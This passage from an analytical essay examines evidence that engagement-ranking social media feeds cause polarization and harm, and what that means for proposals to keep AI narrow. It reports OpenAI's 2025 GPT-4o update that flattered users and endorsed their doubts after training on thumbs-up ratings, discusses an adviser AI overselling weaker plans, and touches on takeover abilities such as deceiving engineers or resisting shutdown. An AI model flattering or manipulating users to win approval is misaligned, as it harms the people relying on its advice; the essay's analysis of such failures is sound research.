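The same three economists compared countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combining 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies over roughly four decades. In the United States, the average gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Polarization rose more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand. It fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany, although internet use grew in all of these countries. Countries where internet use grew faster did not polarize faster. The trends were more closely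 associated with divisions among politicians and with growth in the non-white share of the population.

This counts against any theory in which feeds polarize every society they reach. In the interview that Shah criticized, Tristan Harris replied that polarization reinforces itself, so it would rise only in countries that already had a lot of it. That could be true, but the theory is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance how much existing polarization is enough.

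The figures since 2000 give sceptics less support. The estimated trend is upward in every country except Britain and Germany, though close to flat in Switzerland, Norway and Australia. In the United States, the rise accelerated from 2.8 to 9.3 points a decade. Many of these estimates rest on only three to five surveys, and most are too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In an early draft, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) wrote that the evidence fitted causes peculiar to the United States better than universal ones. In the published paper, they are more cautious, noting that 12 countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

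By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that, in established democracies, studies designed to identify causes largely found that social media and internet use increased polarization. Boxell and colleagues mention one such study, by Lelkes and colleagues, which used differences in state laws affecting broadband access and found that the new media environment made partisan tensions worse. Comparing states can capture some of the effects that neighbours have on one another, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking, because broadband also brings partisan websites and email.

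A platform could combine the advantages of both approaches by changing the ranking for whole towns or language communities on randomly chosen dates. Friends, local newspapers and local politicians would then all face the new ranking at the same time. Facebook's staggered rollout across American colleges allowed a roughly similar comparison for access to a platform, but nobody seems to have published one for ranking.

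### Myanmar and WhatsApp

The gravest harm attributed to a feed occurred in Myanmar. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council had set up a fact-finding mission earlier that year. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", according to Time.

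The mission's report that August was more careful. As Euronews (2018) quotes it, the report called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users took Facebook to be the internet, and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". But Silicon Republic also quotes the mission as saying that the extent to which Facebook posts and messages had led to violence still had to be examined. The mission had strong evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred, but did not claim to have measured the effect.

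The hatred also predated Facebook. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes that the report describes decades of discrimination, with hate speech from the military and non-state groups. Quartz names the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu as a leading source of the propaganda on Facebook, along with government and military accounts. These people wanted to turn the public against the Rohingya and would have used any medium that reached it.

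Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) blames the ranking more directly. It concludes that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" content inciting violence and hatred, substantially increased the risk of mass violence, and so contributed to the harm. The argument about narrow optimizers depends on this claim. It is plausible, since inflammatory posts attract comments and shares, and a ranker that rewards these would spread such posts further. But no one can observe what would have happened in Myanmar in 2017 if Facebook's feed had been chronological, and Amnesty International also documents a failure unrelated to ranking. Meta admitted that in mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country. Competent moderators could have removed many of the posts under any ranking, and without them a chronological feed would still have carried whatever the military's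 accounts posted.

WhatsApp is a rough comparison because it had no ranked feed. In 2018, mobs in several Indian states killed people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on the service. The company responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, a response that makes sense if the danger came from how quickly and easily people could copy messages.

The lynchings show that deadly rumours can spread without an optimizer, though an optimizer might still make a difference. Private messages may be more dangerous in some ways, because a rumour comes from someone the reader knows and outsiders can't see it to correct it. A fair comparison would follow similar rumours through ranked and unranked channels in the same place. Without that comparison, Myanmar is good evidence that a social media platform can contribute to an atrocity, but much weaker evidence that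 the engagement target was responsible.

### Estimating the total

The best-known attempt in this debate to add up the harm is Vendrov and Nixon's estimate that a million healthy life-years are lost annually. Their figure for total use is the right order of magnitude, although they grant that recommenders do not drive all of that time. The weak point is the assumed 1% improvement, because the result is proportional to it. At 0.1% the loss would be 100,000 life-years, and at 10% it would be ten million. The total is large because the audience is huge, but the size of the audience is not evidence for the 1% assumption. If three billion people shared the use equally, a 1% loss would be just under three hours of healthy life per person each year.

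The calculation also compares today's feeds with better ones rather than with no recommender, so it does not measure what the fourth premise claims. Even a feed that benefited everyone would show a loss if it could be improved. The figure covers only the time people spend on the services. Vendrov and Nixon expected larger effects on the rest of users' lives but did not quantify them.

Experiments have not yet produced the assumed improvement. Stray and colleagues detected no change in well-being from the rankings they tested. The Twitter users Milli and colleagues surveyed slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the newest tweets. Neither result rules out a 1% gain from a better design, but an estimate of harm should at least be based on a measured difference between two feeds.

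Any total also has to include the benefits. The study that linked Twitter use to a 0.03 SD rise in polarization also linked it to a 0.11 SD rise in people's sense of belonging. Facebook users who lost reshared posts may have learned less about the news. By the standard measure, social media is still worth far more to most adults than the estimated cost of overuse, and the evidence that a collective trap reverses this comes only from students. These benefits, like most of the measured harms, come from platforms as a whole. A chronological feed would keep many of both, so the case against the optimizer depends on how much ranking changes each.

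## What the case shows about keeping AI narrow

The fifth premise is that keeping a system narrow does not make it safe. This is obviously true if taken literally, since a heat-seeking missile does only one thing and is still dangerous. Feeds are a more interesting example because nobody built them to do harm. If a commercial product with a limited task damaged whole societies by accident, then anyone who hopes to avoid the dangers of advanced AI by building only limited systems needs to explain why those systems would not do the same. Three writers have made well-known proposals of this kind, and all three have also discussed feeds or something close to them.

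### Proposals to keep AI limited

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent pursuing goals in the world. He expects and recommends "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including developing new services. His main example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge to translating, because anything else would waste computation.

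In this proposal, safety comes from a bounded task and a short time horizon. The systems can contain a great deal of knowledge, and Drexler describes them as "not necessarily narrow". A myopic ranker, which scores a set of posts and then stops, fits the proposal's description of a safe system almost perfectly.

Drexler acknowledges that such services can cause harm. He notes that companies already use AI to make games more addictive, to build filter bubbles and to optimize messages for appeal regardless of truth. He foresees "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm", and thinks that preventing this may raise intractable questions of values and policy.

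His analysis of AI advisers helps to explain the problem. Suppose an adviser can offer a client either of two plans, with these invented figures:

| Plan | Chance that the client accepts | Value if followed | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, described honestly | 0.60 | 10 | 6.00 |
| Weaker plan, oversold | 0.95 | 7 | 6.65 |

An adviser that maximizes results will oversell the weaker plan, since a plan produces nothing unless the client accepts it. Drexler's remedy is to reward the adviser for how much a plan would be worth if the client followed it. The sound plan then scores 10 and the weaker one 7, and manipulation gains nothing. But a feed that maximizes clicks is rewarded only for acceptance, so it would show people an oversold post even if the post were worthless. Applying the remedy to a feed would require a measure of what a post is worth to someone who opens it, which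 platforms don't have. Drexler also warns that competition could make the remedy fail. If developers succeed by making advice that people want, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, "just as news stories that maximize attention often are false".

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, prefers the term "tool AI". *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the protein-structure prediction AI whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize. He wants countries to keep developing such tools but hold back AGI until its developers can show that they can control it. He proposes managing the risks of tools through legally binding safety standards, with stricter standards for more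 dangerous tools, just as fentanyl is regulated more strictly than hammers. Because the definition depends on control, it could include a general system, or one that acts on its own, if people could control it.

The essay does not mention feeds, but Tegmark had discussed them two years earlier in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He said that evolution gave humans rules of thumb, such as eating whatever tastes sweet, that can work against them in modern surroundings. Companies now "hack" people, he argued, by using machine learning to find where each person's rules of thumb depart from their interests, and they profit from the difference. He added that social media gives technology companies control over what many people believe is real.

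Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that he could think of few cases in which algorithms had exploited him and done him great harm, though he said he might use Twitter too much. Tegmark answered that these hacks usually work only as long as people don't notice them. That may be true, but if not noticing an influence is treated as evidence of it, nothing a sceptic reports could disprove it. Field experiments are a better guide because they don't depend on users noticing the influence.

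The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and the institute's chief executive. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes forbidding systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these features, with more care for those that have two. He lists AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a bot that bids in auctions among the least problematic systems.

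Aguirre warns that the systems he would permit can still cause harm. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but is not dangerous by nature, and AGI to a pet tiger. He names personalized persuasion and attention capture as a significant threat from the permitted systems, and gives addictive feeds as the existing example. He expects feeds to become content that AI generates for a single person, and AI assistants to replace feeds and search engines as the main channel for persuasion. His remedies include rules on privacy and manipulation, and assistants with a duty to put their users' interests first. *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his newer essays, mentions a race for attention alongside races for attachment, automation and superintelligence.

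So none of the three holds the view that the fifth premise refutes. Drexler and Aguirre give feeds, or very similar products, as examples of what could go wrong with the systems they favour. The case is a more serious challenge to their optimism about managing such harms. Aguirre thinks people can probably manage tools if they have the will and can coordinate, but he concedes that society's failure to control the attention economy "does not bode well".

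### What follows from one harmful system

Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, gives the most popular version of this inference. Belshaw, in *The death of consensus reality*, quotes an interview in which Raskin calls social media "first contact with AI" and says that a "very unsophisticated" AI was enough to produce many terrible outcomes by maximizing engagement.

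If he is right about the outcomes, a narrow system can do great harm, but that doesn't show that narrow systems are as dangerous as general ones. A world that banned AGI and kept its feeds might suffer all the harm that feeds do and still be much safer than a world with both. To argue against a policy of building only narrow AI, a critic would have to show that the policy gives people a false sense of security or diverts attention from systems that need regulating. Feeds are relevant to both claims but don't settle either.

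Raskin's remark also suggests that if a crude optimizer did this much harm, a better one would do more. Whether it would depends on what made the crude one harmful. A ranker that is better at finding infuriating posts would be worse for its users. But some of the harm may come from the ranker being crude, as when it treats an angry reply and a friendly one as the same sign of interest. Better predictions could reduce that harm if the company had a reason to use them that way.

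### Systems that do not plan

Shah doubted that work on recommenders would help with AGI, mainly because recommenders do not plan. Alignment researchers worry about systems that act deliberately and make plans in situations they have never encountered. A ranker only scores the posts it receives. Even the long-horizon systems at YouTube and Kuaishou choose among videos or weights based on what has worked in the past.

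His point was about research priorities, but it also limits what feeds can show about safety. A feed cannot deceive its engineers about its intentions, resist being switched off or copy itself to another computer. Fears of an AI takeover depend on such abilities, so the record of feeds is not a small-scale test of one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice become weaker means of control as AI replaces human labour and thinking. On this account, a system that never plans could still contribute to a catastrophe. Feeds are a plausible early example because they already influence which parts of a culture people see. But the process the paper describes works mainly by replacing people, and people still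 make most of what feeds rank, so feeds can illustrate only a small part of it.

Shah's objection also supports the case for limited AI. Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task has no use for more resources or for self-preservation, however capable it is. Feeds are consistent with this, since companies have optimized them intensively for over a decade and engineers can still replace a ranker without it resisting. If narrowness is meant to keep systems from seeking resources or protecting themselves, it has worked in feeds.

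### Whether the company is to blame

Another objection is that business incentives are at fault. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* describes a tension between media companies' public role, which is to inform and connect people, and their private need for profit. Recommenders that maximize engagement serve the need for profit very effectively, possibly at the expense of the public role. On this view, the harm from feeds is evidence about media that depend on advertising rather than about AI, since newspapers sold scandal long before they had computers.

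The profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because experiments have varied the ranking while the motive stayed the same. Twitter had the same need for revenue whichever feed its users chose, yet Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one. On Bluesky, academics with no advertisements to sell built their own engagement feed, and it too showed more outrage than a chronological feed. A ranker that targets engagement changes what people see, whatever the motive for choosing that target. The profit motive does help explain why companies keep the target after learning of its faults.

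*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* observes that markets, democracies and bureaucracies have always relied on incomplete summaries of what people know and want, such as prices, election results and gross domestic product. An engagement score is another such summary. Unlike these institutions, a ranker applies its summary separately to every person and every post, which no newspaper editor could do.

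It may be impossible to divide the blame between a platform's commercial motive and its ranking algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes platforms as complex systems, like road traffic, whose behaviour arises from their parts in ways that are often hard to predict. If a harm requires both the commercial motive and an efficient ranker, removing either would prevent it, and there is no useful answer to which one caused it.

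In any case, the objection does little to defend a policy of building only narrow AI. The same companies would run many of the permitted tools under the same commercial pressures, which is why Drexler expects competition to favour manipulative services.

### Who can change a feed

Operators can retune a feed or turn it off, but nobody could count on being able to do that with a superintelligent agent. YouTube reported large cuts in recommendations of borderline videos after changing its system, and X said a new multiplier had greatly reduced ragebait. Vendrov and Nixon suggested other changes, such as filtering out text that predictably makes people angry and sending users a monthly summary of their usage. Stanford HAI quotes the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, who says researchers can now measure the gap between what people value and what algorithms amplify, and use the results to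 narrow it.

A feed is therefore a good example of tool AI by Tegmark's definition, since people can control it and it serves a specific goal. However, the definition doesn't specify who controls it or whose goal it serves. The company can change any weight, but the people the feed affects have little or no control over it, since users get only a few settings and non-users get none. When Facebook's staff proposed remedies for angry posts, the company weighed them against lost engagement.

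Outsiders can sometimes force a change, but slowly. Meta agreed to court-enforced limits for teenagers in 2026, eight years after it adopted the "meaningful social interactions" target, and the European findings against TikTok are still provisional. An advocate of limited AI can reply that slow correction is far better than none. Slow correction is a real advantage over a system that resists correction, but only for harms that someone detects and that a society can survive long enough to correct.

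### A small harm as evidence for a large one

The strongest objection to the inference is that the harm is disputed. If someone is 60% confident that engagement ranking has seriously harmed a society, this case alone cannot justify more than 60% confidence that an ordinary narrow product can do so. The experiments give little reason for even that much. They found that ranking can change what people read and, on X, some of their political opinions, but the measured effects on hostility and well-being were small or undetectable.

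One reply is that these experiments miss the effects of changing everyone's feed at once. That is a good reason to keep the question open, but an effect nobody has measured is not proof that narrow AI is dangerous. Another is that it can make sense to act before the evidence is complete. Lamerton, in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, calls the evidence on polarization inconclusive but still sees recommenders as a good place to intervene against "lock-in", in which a harmful feature of a culture persists for a very long time. This may be a good argument for improving feeds, but it does not make their record stronger evidence about other systems.

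The record may even be mildly reassuring. Large companies have spent years optimizing feeds used by billions of people for an imperfect target, and researchers have struggled to find large effects on the average person. If an imperfect target were enough to cause disaster, we would expect to have seen it early in feeds. But this is reassuring only about systems with similarly limited powers. A ranker can choose among existing posts but cannot write one, argue with a user or act outside the feed.

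### Features that make a feed risky

Narrowness is a poor guide to which systems could cause this kind of harm. Four other features of a feed explain more:

- **A human response as the target.** A system that earns its reward from what people do can sometimes earn more by exploiting or changing them.
- **A closed feedback loop.** The system's choices affect the data from which it later learns, so an error or a change in users can reinforce itself.
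- **Mass deployment.** A small effect on each person can add up, and one company's decision reaches everyone at once.
- **Harms that nobody measures.** A company can correct only what it or someone else detects.

The table compares a feed with two other narrow systems and with a general chatbot.

| Feature | Social media feed | Protein-structure predictor | Advertising auction | General chatbot |
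|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Clicks, replies and viewing time | Agreement with measured structures | Revenue from clicks or sales | Predicting text, then ratings and success at tasks |
| Feedback loop | Users' reactions train later versions | Weak, since predictions don't change how proteins fold | Reactions train later versions, and advertisers adapt | Present where companies train on users' feedback |
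| Deployment | Billions of people | Mainly researchers | Billions of people | Hundreds of millions of people or more |
| Detection of harm | Poor for slow or social effects | Good for errors, which experiments can reveal | Good for lost sales, poor for harm to buyers | Good for obvious faults, poor for slow effects |

The protein predictor differs from a feed on almost every point. A protein's shape doesn't depend on whether a researcher likes the predicted structure, and an experiment can show whether the prediction was right. Making the predictor more accurate doesn't create a way to exploit its users. The lesson of feeds hardly applies to it, even though it is at least as narrow as a feed and far better than people at its task. It could still be dangerous in other ways, for instance if someone used it to help design a toxin. The four features concern accidental harm, so misuse needs separate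 safeguards.

An advertising auction has much more in common with a feed. In a simple version, advertisers bid an amount per click and the platform ranks their advertisements by

expected revenue = bid × predicted probability of a click

Suppose an honest lender bids $2 per click and its ad has a 1% chance of being clicked, while a misleading lender bids $5 and its ad has a 0.8% chance. The auction multiplies the bid by the chance of a click, so it values the honest ad at 2 cents and the misleading one at 4 cents. The misleading lender can afford the higher bid because it makes more money from each customer, and some of that money may come from customers who regret the loan. The formula does not account for whether the loan helps or harms the customer.

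This fits poorly with Aguirre's classification, which puts a bot that bids in auctions among the least problematic systems. A bot that bids for antique furniture probably belongs there, but the same software is more problematic when it bids for the attention of people in debt, even though it is no more autonomous, general or capable.

The four features show where to look for harm, but they don't prove that it exists. Advertising has all four, yet removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their polarization. The stakes also depend on what the system chooses and for whom. Netflix's recommender also learns from the reactions of an enormous audience, but a film that someone only half enjoys is a minor loss.

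### General models with the same features

A general chatbot can have all four features too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

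The case closely resembles that of feeds. People's approval served as a proxy for their benefit, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The model's general abilities did not prevent the failure, since a language model can explain why flattery is bad advice and still produce it if training rewards it.

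OpenAI corrected the fault in days, whereas arguments about feeds have lasted for years. This must be partly because anyone could see the problem in a single reply and post a screenshot of it. Nobody can tell from a single post in a feed that the ranking has made someone angrier over several months. A chatbot that was only slightly too agreeable would be harder to catch, and its effects on users might be as hard to measure as a feed's.

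Unlike feeds, chatbots can also make an argument and answer the user's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

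The experts then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. They still lost, but they could tie with an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. This differs considerably from Tegmark's picture of a machine that finds each person's hidden weaknesses. The result is also a clearer case of superhuman influence than anything researchers have shown for a feed, since people competed directly with the machine and lost.

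In those conversations the AI's task was to persuade, whereas a feed influences people a little at a time while they are using it for something else. A chatbot could be made to do the same, for example by slipping an argument against a tax into its answers whenever the subject came up. Its success in open debate would not show whether these small influences add up over months. The altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested had no effect that visibly grew over six months, but that result may not apply to chatbots, because they can tailor an argument to one person's objections.

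A general system is also not necessarily more influential than a narrow one in everyday use. A feed has many opportunities each day to influence someone, while a chatbot may have none until that person asks a relevant question.

### What narrowness can and cannot control

Narrowness limits what a system can do outside its task. A narrow ranker cannot write propaganda, hire an accomplice or plan to keep itself running, but the task it performs can still harm people. A policy that sorts systems only by generality would therefore roughly account for the dangers of systems acting outside their tasks, but miss most of the dangers of the tasks themselves. It would treat the feed, the advertising auction and the protein predictor alike, although only the predictor has a target that does not depend on how people react.

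Limits on computing power have the same weakness. Aguirre supports such limits to prevent superintelligence, but the YouTube ranking network that Wu and colleagues describe has only about 10,000 parameters, so no cap meant for superintelligence would affect it. The network is influential because it ranks videos for a billion people.

It's also becoming harder to say which systems are narrow. Grok labels posts before X's ranker scores them, and agents built on Gemini redesign rankers at YouTube. Drexler's proposal allows such combinations, since general abilities would emerge from many services working together, but he warns that combined services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Krueger and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in simulations, where selection among short-sighted learners produced behaviour that increased later rewards. Assessing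 each part on its own would have missed this behaviour.

Tegmark's call for quantitative safety standards is the most useful part of these proposals for dealing with feeds. He points out that American regulators require drug companies to measure benefits and side effects before a drug goes on sale. Platforms already have most of what such a standard would need, because they test changes on random groups of users before launch. A regulator could require those tests to report hostility, regret and unwanted use alongside engagement, and could require larger, town-by-town trials for changes whose effects might spread from person to person. The same rule could cover a chatbot trained on users' approval and exempt a protein predictor, without anyone having to decide which is narrow.
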